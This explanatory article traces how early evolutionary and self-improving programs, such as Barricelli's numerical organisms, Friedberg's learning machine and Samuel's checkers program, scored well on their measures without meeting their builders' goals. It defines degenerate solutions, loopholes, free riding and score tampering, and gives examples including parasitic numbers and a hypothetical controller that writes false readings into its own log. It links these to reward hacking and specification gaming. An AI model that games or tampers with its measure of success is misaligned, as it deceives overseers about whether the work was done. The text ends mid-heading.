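# How early evolutionary and self-improving programs exploited their own measures of success, from Barricelli to EURISKO

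## What does it mean for a program to exploit its own measure of success?

Artificial evolution and self-improvement are two old methods for making a computer find something its programmer did not know how to write down. In artificial evolution, the computer keeps a population of candidates, copies some of them with small random changes, and discards the rest. A self-improving program rates and changes its own parts as it runs, such as its rules or the numbers in its formulas, usually without keeping a population.

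Both methods are nearly as old as the electronic computer. *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015) repeats an estimate that people came up with the idea of digital evolution independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1950, Alan Turing described a version that combined mutations to a program with feedback from a person. He had already tried something similar, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian scientist, got further in 1953 with a small universe of self-copying numbers. In *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli’s “Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione”*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) believe that his 1954 paper, printed in an Italian journal, was the first publication on experiments in computational evolution.

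Over the next thirty years, several such programs succeeded by their own measures without doing what their builders wanted. Explaining how this happened requires a few concepts, starting with the loop that drives an evolving population.

### Variation, scoring and selection

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of first-hand stories from people who evolve things on computers. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness, whatever the material. On a computer, replication means copying a data structure in memory, and variation means altering the copy at random. Selection often works like horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals have foals. In software, a rule called a *fitness function* takes the breeder's place and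 determines which candidates the computer copies and which it drops. To evolve a walking robot, one might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls.

Suppose the computer makes a hundred controllers at random. It tests each one and records its distance, keeps the twenty best, replaces the other eighty with altered copies of those twenty, and starts again. Most alterations do harm and disappear at the next scoring. A few help, and they spread over later generations. Because the loop selects only on current distance, it will usually discard a change that reduces distance now, even if that change would have increased it ten generations later.

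A self-improving program also tries changes and keeps some of them, but the changes are to itself. For example, a program that plays a board game might judge each position by a formula that gives three points for every extra piece and one point for every extra legal move. Such a formula is called an *evaluation function*. In other programs, evaluation functions rate rules and ideas, including the program's own. After some games, the program might raise the weight on pieces to four and lower the weight on legal moves, which changes how it chooses its moves.

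A program that rates its own rules or weights faces two complications that a simple evolving population mostly avoids. The first is *credit assignment*, which means deciding which rules or weights deserve credit or blame for a result. A game of sixty moves, for example, ends in a single win or loss. The second is where the ratings are stored. A fitness function normally sits in the experimenter's code, separate from the candidates it scores. When a program rates its own rules, the ratings may be ordinary data in the same memory as the rules, so a rule that can rewrite data can in principle rewrite a rating.

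### The goal and the measure

A builder's goal, such as "walk well" or "play well", is an outcome that a person would recognise and approve of. Both kinds of program contain only a *measure*, which is whatever the program is selected or rated on, and not the goal itself. A measure is a *proxy* when it stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. To *exploit* a measure is to do well on it without achieving the goal it stands for.

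A program's measure of success can differ from the goal it stands for, as an invented example shows. A fruit grower wants a machine that picks ripe apples and sets up an evolutionary search over picking routines. Counting ripe apples takes a trained eye, so the grower instead scores each routine by the weight of the basket after ten minutes. Each apple weighs 150 grams.

| Generation | What the best routine does | Basket weight (the measure) | Ripe apples (the goal) |
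|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gropes about and finds a few ripe apples | 1.5 kg | 10 |
| 10 | Picks ripe apples steadily | 6 kg | 40 |
| 20 | Strips the branches, ripe or not, and takes 60 apples | 9 kg | 25 |
| 30 | Scoops stones off the ground | 15 kg | 0 |

Up to generation 10, more weight means more ripe apples, so the proxy works and the grower has good reason to trust the scale. After that, the weight keeps rising while the harvest collapses. Nothing in the column of weights marks the change. Someone who read only the scores would conclude that generation 30 was the best so far, and the copying step ranks it the same way because it compares only kilograms.

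The example also shows that more searching does not solve the problem, because a longer run or a larger population gives the search more chances to find stones. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often simpler than achieving the desired outcome. They connect this with Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, two statements of the idea that a social statistic becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. They suggest that a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its practitioners. This is an informed guess, since they asked on mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes, and such a collection cannot show how often evolutionary runs go as planned.

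In hindsight, the grower should have said "apples, not stones", but nobody writes that down because every orchard worker already knows that stones are not fruit. In several of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, the fitness function likewise left out something that was obvious to the experts. Lehman and colleagues also warn readers about hindsight bias, the habit of overestimating how predictable an event was once one knows of it. Writing a program does not by itself enable someone to predict what it will produce, and for many programs the only way to find out is to run them.

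### Four kinds of exploitation

A *degenerate solution* is a trivial answer that scores well. For example, a translation program scored on how few grammatical errors it makes could get a perfect score by outputting a blank page.

A *loophole* is a way to score that the written rules allow but the people who wrote them did not foresee. In an imaginary race between simulated boats, the first boat to touch both the starting and finishing lines wins. A search program exploits a loophole in this rule by producing a boat long enough to touch both lines at once.

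*Free riding* means gaining copies or credit from another component's work. For example, a parcel-routing program might give a point to every rule that was active when a parcel arrived. A rule that switches on for every parcel and changes nothing would then collect more points than any rule that does the routing.

*Tampering* means changing the record or code used to compute the score. A heating controller rated on its temperature log might write "20 degrees" into the log every hour and leave the boiler off.

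These categories overlap somewhat. The blank page could also count as a loophole, since the rules allowed it and nobody foresaw it. The useful difference is how much the answer engages with the task. A degenerate solution does almost nothing, whereas the long boat still has to float, and some loopholes take a good deal of construction to exploit. Free riding and tampering are easier to tell apart because each needs a particular kind of system. Free riding requires several components and some way for benefits to spill from one to another, while tampering requires write access to whatever holds the score. A program's design therefore determines much of how it can go wrong before anyone runs it. For example, a candidate that can only output a move in a game cannot edit its score.

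The later literature on machine learning has its own names for this territory, chiefly "reward hacking" and "specification gaming".

None of these words implies an intention. Lehman and colleagues, like others who work with such systems, talk freely of cheating and outwitting, but they also state that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity. No apple-picking routine in the table has any representation of the grower, the scale or the difference between fruit and stone. One routine happened to move its scoop lower than another, its basket came out heavier, and the computer copied it. Similarly, if a program favours rules with high ratings, it will favour a rule that raises its own rating as a side effect, whether or not anything in the machine could be called a motive. An exploit is therefore weak evidence of cleverness, because random changes and a comparison of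 two numbers are enough to produce one.

### Selection without a score

Unlike the programs discussed so far, Barricelli's first experiments had no score for the builder's code to compute and compare. Barricelli (1962), in *Numerical testing of evolution theories*, describes evolution experiments that he ran on the electronic computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He gave the machine a set of copying rules. In the simplest version, which fits on squared paper, a positive number places a copy of itself that many squares to the right in the next row, and a negative number places its copy to the left. Another rule determines what happens when two numbers land on the same square. The procedure never evaluates the numbers, but Barricelli points out that those best able to survive under the rules will survive and the others will gradually disappear.

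Taylor distinguishes two kinds of artificial evolution in *Creativity in Evolution*. In most artificial evolution, an extrinsic fitness function selects the individuals that meet some criterion, and the population climbs towards a fixed peak and tends to stay there. In the second kind, individuals compete for a limited resource they need to persist, such as memory or processor time, and selection is intrinsic to that competition. Taylor puts Barricelli's work in this group, together with Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that Thomas Ray described in 1991. With no outside criterion, an individual's fitness depends on its neighbours and changes when they do.

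*How Information Evolves (2026)* interprets the same contrast statistically. Patterns that last longer are present more often when patterns combine to form new ones, so persistence takes the place of a fitness function supplied by a programmer.

Ray thought it essential that there be no explicit score. In *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, Taylor (2014) reports Ray's argument that a simulator that does the copying itself must also fix the grounds of selection in advance, whereas programs that copy themselves can develop ways of using one another that no designer would have listed. Taylor thinks this goes too far, since self-copying alone does not guarantee that new kinds of interaction can arise. He also notes that others in the field object that the programmer always designs some part of the reproduction process. On that view, Barricelli's copying rules shaped what could win as surely as a formula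 would have, though they were harder to read as a statement of what he wanted.

Many systems lie between the two poles. In Avida, a successor to Tierra, programs copy themselves but can do so faster by solving problems the experimenter has chosen. Barricelli later used a simple game to decide which of two rivals could reproduce into a contested space. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup (2026)* describes a system that supplies random starting programs, mutation, and a check that lets programs interact more often if they solve a given polynomial. The system itself never copies programs, but self-copying programs still appeared. Programs that solved their polynomial perfectly but could not copy themselves were overwritten. Over a million epochs, the lineages that came to dominate tended both to copy themselves and to solve the problem.

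Even where nobody set a score, an entity can exploit a measure of success if the system's builder hoped for a particular result. Barricelli, for example, hoped for an evolutionary process resembling the biological one. The number of copies an entity leaves then serves as the measure, and an entity can leave many copies while contributing nothing to what the builder hoped to see. As biology, it is fair to treat whatever multiplies as a legitimate result of the experiment, since no target was stated, but the builder's hopes still provide a standard for identifying exploitation. Free riding carries over to this setting with the same definition, but tampering with a score does not, because there is no record to alter.

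### The systems and their measures

Lawrence Fogel evolved *finite-state machines*, simple devices that move between a limited number of internal states as they read symbols. Douglas Lenat's program AM used *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, to propose mathematical concepts. His other program, EURISKO, could also rate and rewrite its heuristics. Tierra and Karl Sims's virtual creatures, whose bodies and movements evolved together, came later and are included for comparison.

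| Date | System | Builder | Machine | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–56 | Self-copying numbers | Nils Aall Barricelli | Computer of the Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | No score: survival under the copying rules |
| 1958–59 | Learning machine | Richard Friedberg | Simulated computer on an IBM 704 | Whether the output was correct |
| 1959 | Checkers program | Arthur Samuel | IBM 704 | Agreement between a quick rating of a position and a rating after looking ahead; games won |
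| 1960s | Evolved finite-state machines | Lawrence Fogel and colleagues | Finite-state machines simulated in software | Payoff for predicting the next symbol in a sequence |
| 1976 | AM | Douglas Lenat | PDP-10 | Its own ratings of how interesting a concept or task was |
| About 1981–83 | EURISKO | Douglas Lenat | Xerox Lisp workstations | Worth, a number from 0 to 1000 for each concept and heuristic; for game fleets, simulated battles |
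| 1991 | Tierra | Thomas Ray | Virtual computer in software | No score: self-copying in limited memory |
| 1994 | Virtual creatures | Karl Sims | Simulated physical world | Set behaviours, such as average ground speed over ten simulated seconds |

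## How did parasites prosper in Barricelli's numerical evolution?

Barricelli wanted to find out whether copying, mutation and selection are enough to start an evolution like the one that produced plants and animals, and he suspected that they are not. In his 1954 paper, translated into English by Giulia Bianchi and Tim Taylor as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), he reasons that Darwin's principle makes evolution a purely statistical matter. The principle should then apply to anything that reproduces and mutates, whether viruses or numbers.

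Numbers with only those two abilities adapt in a limited way. The values that survive best under a given copying rule take over the row, and then adaptation stops. Barricelli observed that the numbers remain plain numbers however many mutations occur. He thought single genes were similarly limited, because most exist in only two forms and selection can only pick the better one.

Barricelli wanted to add symbiosis. According to the *symbiogenesis theory*, complex organisms arose when simpler ones began to live together. George Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, traces the theory to two Russian botanists, Konstantin Merezhkovsky in 1909 and Boris Kozo-Polyansky in 1924. In Barricelli's version, genes descend from independent virus-like organisms that joined forces. This solves the shortage of variety because the possible combinations multiply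 with each added gene. One gene with two forms provides two variants for selection, while twenty such genes in one organism provide 2²⁰, or slightly more than a million.

This could be tested on bacteria or viruses, which evolve quickly, but an experimenter who sees them adapt cannot easily tell what caused the change or rule out the inheritance of acquired characteristics. With numbers, Barricelli knew every law of their world because he had written them all.

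### A rule that forces numbers into company

Barricelli designed the copying rule so that a number could multiply only when other numbers were present. Each square in a row is empty or holds one number, and the row below is the next generation. A number *n* moves *n* squares, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. If it lands directly below a different number *m*, a second copy of *n* appears in the new row, *m* squares from where *n* started. If that copy also lands below a different number, the rule can produce another copy.

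A number that is alone in an empty row, or surrounded only by identical numbers, therefore keeps moving forever without multiplying. But two different numbers can be enough for multiplication, as the pair 1, −1 shows.

| Generation | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 1 | −1 | | |
| 1 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

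In generation 0, the 1 is in square 3 and the −1 is in square 4. The 1 moves one square to the right and lands below the −1. Because −1 is a different number, a second 1 appears in square 2, one square to the left of the first one's starting square. The −1 does the same in mirror image. It moves to square 3, below the 1, and a second −1 appears in square 5. There are now four numbers, and in the next generation there are six.

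If two numbers land on the same square and are equal, one stays. If they differ, both disappear and leave a collision mark. Barricelli produced mutations by replacing some of these marks with new numbers. One of his rules applies when the square above the collision is empty. The new number is then the distance between the nearest numbers on either side of that empty square, with a plus sign if those two numbers have the same sign and a minus sign if they do not. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the first row determines all later rows. Barricelli had also tried mutations based on random numbers, with comparable results.

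A row that starts with a few 5s, 1s and −3s, with no mutation, settles within a few generations into the repeating pattern (5, −3, 1, −3, 0, −3, 1, 0), where 0 stands for an empty square. Each new row contains the same pattern, shifted along. None of the three numbers could multiply alone, but together they fill the row. Barricelli called such a group a *symbioorganism*, meaning a self-reproducing structure made of several self-reproducing parts.

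Barricelli had written the need for partners into the rule, so the formation of partnerships was not a discovery. He could only test what happened next, particularly whether such groups would change, compete and grow more complex.

### From squared paper to the Princeton computer

The groups could form from a random start. In one trial, Barricelli filled the first row by tossing two coins for each square. Two heads meant 1, two tails meant −1, and a mixed result left the square empty. He then followed 80 squares for about a hundred generations. Other numbers arose by mutation, and several different symbioorganisms formed.

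A longer run needed a computer. Dyson, in *Barricelli's Universe*, dates the first one to 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, when Barricelli loaded the machine at the Institute for Advanced Study with random numbers he had drawn from a shuffled deck of cards. According to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (2014), the computer ran weather forecasts by day and weapons calculations for Los Alamos by night. Its memory held 40,960 bits. Barricelli's world was a ring of 512 squares of eight bits each, so one generation took up a tenth of the memory.

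Barricelli continued the experiments in 1954 and 1956, and the longest went past 5,000 generations. Much of what he saw encouraged him. When he randomly deleted a large share of the numbers in about five neighbouring symbioorganisms, they restored the original pattern together in a few generations, though none could have recovered alone. Symbioorganisms could also cross, producing offspring that combined traits of both parents. For example, (9, −11, 1, −7) and (5, −11, 1, −3) produced (5, −11, 1, −7) in one order and (9, −11, 1, −3) in the reverse order. Crossing mattered more than mutation for progress. In a 1957 passage quoted by Dyson, Barricelli reports that most of the new varieties able to expand came from crossing, even though mutations were much more frequent.

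### How the parasites lived

The coin-toss trial that produced several healthy symbioorganisms also produced the pattern (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 0). By itself, this pattern lost its elements one by one until nothing was left. When Barricelli sowed it together with (1, −1), the pair from the table above, it reproduced normally and the (1, −1) pattern gradually disappeared. He called the first pattern a parasite and the second its host.

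One isolated set of those five numbers does not decline under the two copying rules exactly as Barricelli states them. The next row contains 1, −2, an empty square, and then the complete set again. Either the printed sequence contains an error or the trial depended on something besides those two rules. His general point does not depend on this pattern, because he describes parasitism as very common in his experiments and as one of the main difficulties in running them. A parasite often destroyed a whole species and then died out for lack of a host.

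The copying rule explains how a number can benefit so much from its neighbours. Suppose a row has a 2 in the first square, a 5 in the third and a 3 in the sixth. The 2 moves two squares and lands below the 5, so a second 2 appears five squares from the starting point. That copy lands below the 3, so a third 2 appears three squares from the starting point. The 5 and the 3 each land below an empty square and move on without multiplying. After one generation there are three 2s but still only one 5 and one 3, although the 5 and the 3 made the extra 2s possible.

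A number that is repeatedly in such a position can reproduce faster than the organism around it. Dyson reports that parasites, especially ones consisting of a single number, infested the first experiments in 1953, overwhelmed more complex organisms and stopped evolution. Barricelli responded by changing the copying rule so that these parasites could not reproduce more than once per generation, which Dyson describes as closing a loophole. Barricelli wrote in 1957 that without their speed, the most primitive parasites could hardly compete with better organised species, and that a number that would have been a dangerous parasite elsewhere might become a harmless or even useful gene.

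Barricelli took away the parasites' advantage, which was several copies per generation, and left the rest to competition. He did not ban parasites or program the computer to recognise them.

### Universes that stopped evolving

Besides having trouble with parasites, the Princeton runs often stagnated. A single primitive variety of symbioorganism would fill the whole ring within a few hundred generations, and then nothing changed. Barricelli called this state "organized homogeneity". The table of 1s and −1s shows how this can happen. Its pattern spreads without any collisions between different numbers, and collisions are the only source of mutations, so no new number can appear once the pattern has filled the ring.

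A pattern that fills every available square and never changes scores perfectly if success is measured by surviving copies. This is close to a degenerate solution, and an uninteresting one, since Barricelli hoped to watch organisms develop.

Barricelli tried other mutation rules. Often these produced a different final organism, better adapted to the new rule. In many other cases the whole ring fell into disorder, which he called "disorganized homogeneity". Apparently the last surviving organism had been a parasite, which died out when its hosts were gone. New organisms occasionally arose by chance in the disorder, but something always destroyed them promptly. Barricelli admitted that he did not entirely understand this. His best guess was that a mutation rule that encourages parasites, and then lets them use up their hosts, could be expected to end that way.

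Each copy that such a parasite makes counts as a success in that generation even though it harms the host, and nothing in the copying rules reflects that harm until the host is gone.

Varying the environment finally worked. Barricelli applied different mutation rules in different sections of each ring and ran several rings in parallel with slightly different copying rules. Every 200 or 500 generations, the computer exchanged a stretch of 50 to 100 consecutive numbers between two rings. A pattern that was unbeatable under one set of rules now met patterns that had evolved under different rules, and if one ring became uniform, numbers from another could break the deadlock.

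The exchange may have been important in one run from 1956. By generation 600, a single species in a few interbreeding varieties occupied the ring. The species and its parasites were still evolving at generation 1000, but at generation 1100 the ring was almost entirely disorganised. The species then came back, though Barricelli could not say whether a remnant had survived in one region or an exchange had reintroduced it. Its descendants became more complex, and selection replaced every number in the original pattern several times. By about generation 1800, the pattern repeated only every 72 squares. Evolution then slowed, and Barricelli ended the run at generation 5000.

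Barricelli wrote that he did not yet sufficiently understand the reasons for the earlier difficulties or why the procedure had succeeded. When he later tried to apply the same idea, he found that it was more likely than not to fail unless he reused the same combination of mutation and copying rules. He had therefore found, possibly with some luck, one set of conditions under which evolution continued, but no general method for keeping it going.

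### The competition tests

Without a score, it is hard to tell whether a population is improving or merely changing. Barricelli addressed this by making organisms from different stages of the long experiment compete for the same ring.

In all three tests, the type that had evolved longest won. Barricelli first put an organism from generation 1800 next to its relative from generation 5000. The earlier type was losing ground rapidly within twelve generations and had disappeared within 27. The second test matched two organisms of another line, one from generation 2500 and one from generation 4000. These could still interbreed, but after 35 generations the later type's genes had taken over the entire ring. In the final test, an organism from generation 5000 eliminated two others.

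Barricelli concluded that evolution improves the ability to survive, and he described an organism's genetic structure as a kind of coded survival strategy. The tests support this in a narrow sense. They could have gone the other way, and they rule out the possibility that the population had only drifted from one equally good pattern to another. However, he ran only three, using the same rules and the same regions of the ring as in the run that had bred the contestants, so they show little about how these organisms would have fared under other rules. They also measured only survival, which selection had favoured from the beginning, so an efficient parasite with a plentiful host would presumably have done well in them too.

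The old problem may not have fully gone away in the later tests, since after generation 4000 one type of organism invaded all the parallel rings and wiped out its main rival. Barricelli thought the same process could explain why all life on Earth seems related. In his view, many forms may arise at the start, but strong competition eventually leaves descendants of only one.

### Modern reconstructions

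Barricelli's results depended heavily on a particular combination of rules, so it matters whether others can reproduce them. For decades few people could try, because the 1954 paper was hard to find and in Italian. In *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted*, Taylor (2026) writes that he has rewritten the simulation in C++ to regenerate the paper's figures, and he has published the code and the new figures. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, report replicating Barricelli's one-dimensional worlds and extending them to two dimensions, also with public code. Like Barricelli, they emphasize that a uniform world under a single rule produces symbioorganisms but no open-ended evolution, while a patchwork of rules sustains change for longer.

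A simplified version by the programmer akkartik (2024) helps explain the patterns. It has no mutation, and colliding numbers always destroy each other. Stable patterns still appeared from every random start he tried. One consists of two numbers that move three squares to the left, followed by three that move two squares to the right. Each number leaves its neighbours behind, but the arrangement survives because the field repeats every five squares, so moving three to the left leads to the same place in the pattern as moving two to the right. More complicated patterns in his version needed both copying and destruction to stay stable.

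So the spontaneous appearance of symbioorganisms seems robust, and arithmetic explains part of it. It is less certain that parasites appear as reliably, since akkartik had not reproduced any when he wrote and listed them among his open questions. He also had a proof that complex organisms cannot arise from a field of 1s and −1s under his simplified rules, although Barricelli obtained them from such a field with mutation switched on. Small differences in the rules clearly change what can evolve.

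The digital art organisation Rhizome has shown a visual reconstruction of Barricelli's numerical evolution by the media theorist Alexander Galloway. It gives each group of numbers its own colour, so viewers can see organisms arise, spread and die out as patches with moving borders.

### Was this exploitation at all?

Because the experiment had no score to exploit, the parasites can count as a legitimate result, and Barricelli partly treated them that way. He listed parasitism alongside self-reproduction, crossing and self-repair as life-like properties, and he counted them all as evidence for his theory.

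Barricelli said he wanted the copying rule to make symbiotic cooperation necessary, by letting a number reproduce only in the company of different numbers. But the rule used a much simpler condition as a proxy for cooperation, which was whether a number had landed below a different one. Organisms whose members help each other multiply meet this condition, but so does a lone number that lands below its neighbours and does nothing to help them multiply.

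Barricelli's own behaviour also favours this second answer. When single-number parasites took over the early runs, he changed the rule to remove their advantage because they were preventing what he wanted to see, and by that standard they were free riders.

The second answer fits those parasites well, but in 1957 Barricelli described how a parasite might turn into a useful gene once it had lost its speed. According to the symbiogenesis theory, genes began as independent organisms that joined others and stayed. The same number could therefore be a free rider in one generation and part of a working organism some hundreds of generations later. A rule strict enough to remove every free rider at once might also have removed some of the numbers that could later have formed the cooperative organisms he was looking for.

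### Tac-Tix: a game decides who reproduces

The Princeton organisms did nothing except persist, however complex they became. Barricelli wondered whether he could select symbioorganisms for a task if he could measure how well they performed it. He chose Tac-Tix, a game by the Danish inventor Piet Hein that Martin Gardner had described in *Scientific American* in 1958.

The game has few rules but still gives a beginner something to learn. Two players take turns removing counters from a square grid, which was six by six in Barricelli's experiment. On each turn, a player may take any number of counters from a single row or column, as long as there are no gaps between them. Published versions differ on whether the player who takes the last counter wins or loses.

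To make his rows of numbers play a game, Barricelli moved to an IBM 704, first at New York University in 1959 and then at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1960. As Dyson explains, Barricelli's code translated the numbers of a symbioorganism into a sequence of instructions from a limited set, and this sequence chose the moves. Barricelli compared this to how a cell builds proteins from its DNA. In Princeton an organism had consisted only of its genes, but now the genes also produced a program that played the game. Memory was scarce, so the computer built this program only when a game was due and deleted it afterwards.

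The game then entered the evolution only when two symbioorganisms competed to reproduce into the same location. They played each other, and, as Ashford and colleagues describe it, the winner got the right to reproduce. Copying otherwise followed the same kind of rules as before. The game gave the system a measure of success chosen from outside, which the earlier worlds had lacked.

Winning is an imperfect sign of skill, however, because it depends on the opponent. In a population of very weak players, a slightly better one wins most of its games. Barricelli therefore also developed an objective measure of the quality of a game that did not depend on who had won. On his scale, a quality of 1 corresponded to a complete human beginner in the first few games. Unlike the competition tests, this measure let him check progress without relying on wins against other members of the same population.

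The check showed a small but significant improvement in game quality over 2,300 generations. Barricelli estimated that the average might need 10,000 generations to rise above 1, or about 80 hours of computing on the IBM 704. In 1963 he used the much larger Atlas computer at Manchester University and briefly reached this level, but saw no further improvement. Dyson reports that Barricelli blamed the tight limits on how many instructions and how much machine time each organism could use. That may be correct, but the result also fits other explanations. For example, if organisms can reproduce by beating weak rivals, there is little pressure to play very well.

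A parasite appeared in this experiment as well, and Barricelli found the infection it caused startling. The parasite never developed a strategy of its own that worked at all. It depended entirely on its host, both to play against uninfected organisms and to pass the infection on to them.

The measure for Tac-Tix could hardly have prevented this, because it did not solve the credit assignment problem. If a component that plays badly can attach itself to one that plays tolerably, both benefit from the same victory. A similar problem appeared two decades later in EURISKO, where a heuristic could get credit for work it had not done.

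The Tac-Tix parasite was also milder than its predecessors. The one in the coin-toss trial had gradually destroyed its host, but Barricelli reported at the end of the 1962 paper that this one caused limited injuries and left its host alive. He listed this as another life-like phenomenon, since many natural infections behave the same way. A plausible reason for the difference is that the Tac-Tix parasite spread by winning games, so selection would tend to favour infections that left the host able to win.

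## How could Friedberg's and Samuel's learning programs improve a score without improving at the task?

The credit assignment problem behind the Tac-Tix parasite also affected two learning programs at IBM in the same years. Richard Friedberg's program wrote machine code, and Arthur Samuel's played checkers. The problem was easier to see in these programs because their builders had to write an explicit rule for dividing credit.

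### Credit for every instruction

Friedberg was a second-year medical student who ran his tests at IBM's research center in Poughkeepsie in the summer of 1957. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that he used an IBM 704 to simulate a small computer named Herman, a "teacher" and a "learner". He wanted to know whether the three together would have to try an astronomical number of methods or would show some judgment.

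In *A Learning Machine* (1958), Friedberg proposed that a computer try many programs and then choose, for each location in the program, the instruction that most often accompanied a successful result. According to Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a generator produces a random program of 64 instructions, the simulated computer runs it, and the machine records success or failure. Each success raises the chance that the program's instructions will appear again in the same locations. Only the final result counts, so an instruction can become more likely to reappear even if it contributed nothing to the success.

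One task was to compute the AND of two stored bits, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. An invented example with only two locations shows how the credit spreads. Location 1 holds either "write the AND of the two bits as the answer" or "write 0 as the answer". Location 2 holds either "copy cell 40 to cell 41" or "clear cell 42". The task uses none of these cells, so neither of location 2's instructions can affect the answer. If the four possible pairs of bits occur equally often, always writing 0 is right three times out of four.

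| Runs | Location 1 | Location 2 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Write the AND | Copy cell 40 | 40 |
| 20 | Write 0 | Copy cell 40 | 15 |
| 20 | Write the AND | Clear cell 42 | 20 |
| 40 | Write 0 | Clear cell 42 | 30 |

Each of the four instructions ran 60 times. The AND instruction earned 60 credits and "write 0" earned 45. The copy instruction earned 55 and the clear instruction 50, although both are useless. The copy instruction earned more than the clear instruction only because it happened to run more often alongside the AND instruction. Over many more runs, with each paired equally often with AND and "write 0", the gap would close, but both would still earn credit in seven runs out of eight.

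This is free riding, and here it does no harm because the program works anyway. It becomes a problem when credit has to guide the search towards a solution that needs several instructions. Suppose no single instruction computes AND, and the program has to copy the first bit into the answer and then clear the answer if the second bit is 0. Copying the first bit is half of this solution, but by itself it gives the right answer for three of the four pairs, as often as the degenerate solution of always writing 0. The credits therefore can't be used to distinguish a step towards the solution from the degenerate one.

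### Slower than chance

Minsky reports that Friedberg's machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than expected from pure chance. *Some experiments in machine learning*, a 1959 conference paper, reports that the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. A task composed of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million hours of computing.

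A machine with a learning rule could do worse than one without. Minsky's explanation starts from *hill-climbing*, which means making small changes and keeping those that improve the result. He thought that for really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all is a more basic trouble than the usual worry, getting stuck on a minor one. In such problems, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one, so the landscape is mostly flat areas, which he called mesas. A search that takes small steps across a mesa wanders without learning anything.

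This could slow down a program search. Suppose, for illustration, that only four of the 64 instructions affect the answer. Then 15 out of 16 single-instruction changes produce a program that behaves exactly like the previous one. A blind search avoids this waste because it draws 64 new instructions each time. In this example the effect slows the search by a factor of 16 rather than 1,000, but a rule that also favours instructions from past successes keeps the search in the same area for longer.

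In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the system's performance. They also ran machines without the scoring mechanism for comparison and concluded that grading individual instructions can help learning. According to Minsky, their changes, along with some useful instructions supplied at the start, brought the system to only a little worse than chance.

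Minsky rejected their conclusion. He argued that each improvement could have worked simply because it made the search take larger steps, and so made it more random. If a machine performs worse than chance and approaches the chance level as it becomes more random, that is no evidence that its learning rule works. He wanted to see at least some better-than-chance results first. The comparison with unscored machines does not refute this objection, because a scored machine can do better than an unscored one while both do worse than blind search.

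Minsky blamed credit assignment. In his view, credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that perform a function together, such as subroutines, so rewarding instructions one by one could not be expected to work well. Friedberg and colleagues had some success when they broke a problem into parts and solved them in order of difficulty, but Minsky pointed out that this demonstration used no reinforcement.

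The slowness was a real failure, and both Minsky and Friedberg's own group attributed it at least partly to the mesas. The rule itself leads to useless instructions getting credit, but it is harder to say how much of the thousandfold slowdown this caused.

### How Samuel's program rated a position

Samuel worked on machine learning in his spare time for some years. He completed his first checkers program that could learn in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. A player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move, usually by capturing all of the opponent's pieces. No computer could follow every line of play to the end, because a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves.

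The program therefore looked a few moves ahead and rated the positions it reached. As Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), explains, the rating was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each *t* is a term that compares the two sides on a feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the center by kings (promoted pieces). Each *w* is a weight the program could change. The program used 16 of these terms at a time and kept 22 more in reserve. It computed piece advantage separately, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, and learning could not change that part of the score.

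Suppose the program has two possible moves. After move A, the opponent's possible replies lead to positions rated +5 or −3. After move B, they lead to positions rated +2 or +1. The program scores each move as if the opponent will choose the reply with the lower rating, so A is worth −3 and B is worth +1. It plays B and assigns +1 to the current position. Samuel's program did this over a tree usually at least three moves deep, and it looked further whenever captures were pending.

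### Learning from a later rating

Samuel eased the credit assignment problem by having his program learn after almost every move instead of once per game. The program saved its rating of a position, made its move, waited for the reply, and then rated the new position by looking ahead. He called the difference between the later rating and the earlier one *delta*.

For example, the program might rate a position at +6, made up of +10 for center control and −4 for exposed pieces. One move later, the look-ahead gives +9, so delta is +3 and the earlier rating seems to have been too low. Center control should probably have had more weight, and exposed pieces less. If delta had been negative, the correction would have gone the other way.

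For every term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta, and it set the weights from these correlations rather than applying each correction directly. It gave the term with the strongest correlation the maximum weight and scaled the other weights down in powers of two. This scaling magnified small differences in correlation. After 42 games in one series, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 and the twelfth had 0.10, but the leading term's weight was more than 16,000 times as large.

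Samuel reasoned that looking ahead makes up for a poor formula, so a rating after look-ahead should usually be more accurate than one without it. If a position's rating without look-ahead always matched its rating with look-ahead, and the same held for each later position, the first rating would in effect account for play to the end of the game.

Minsky described a general version of this arrangement, in which a machine learns to reward itself instead of waiting for a trainer. He thought it powerful in principle but saw an obvious pitfall: "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

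### The formula that is never wrong

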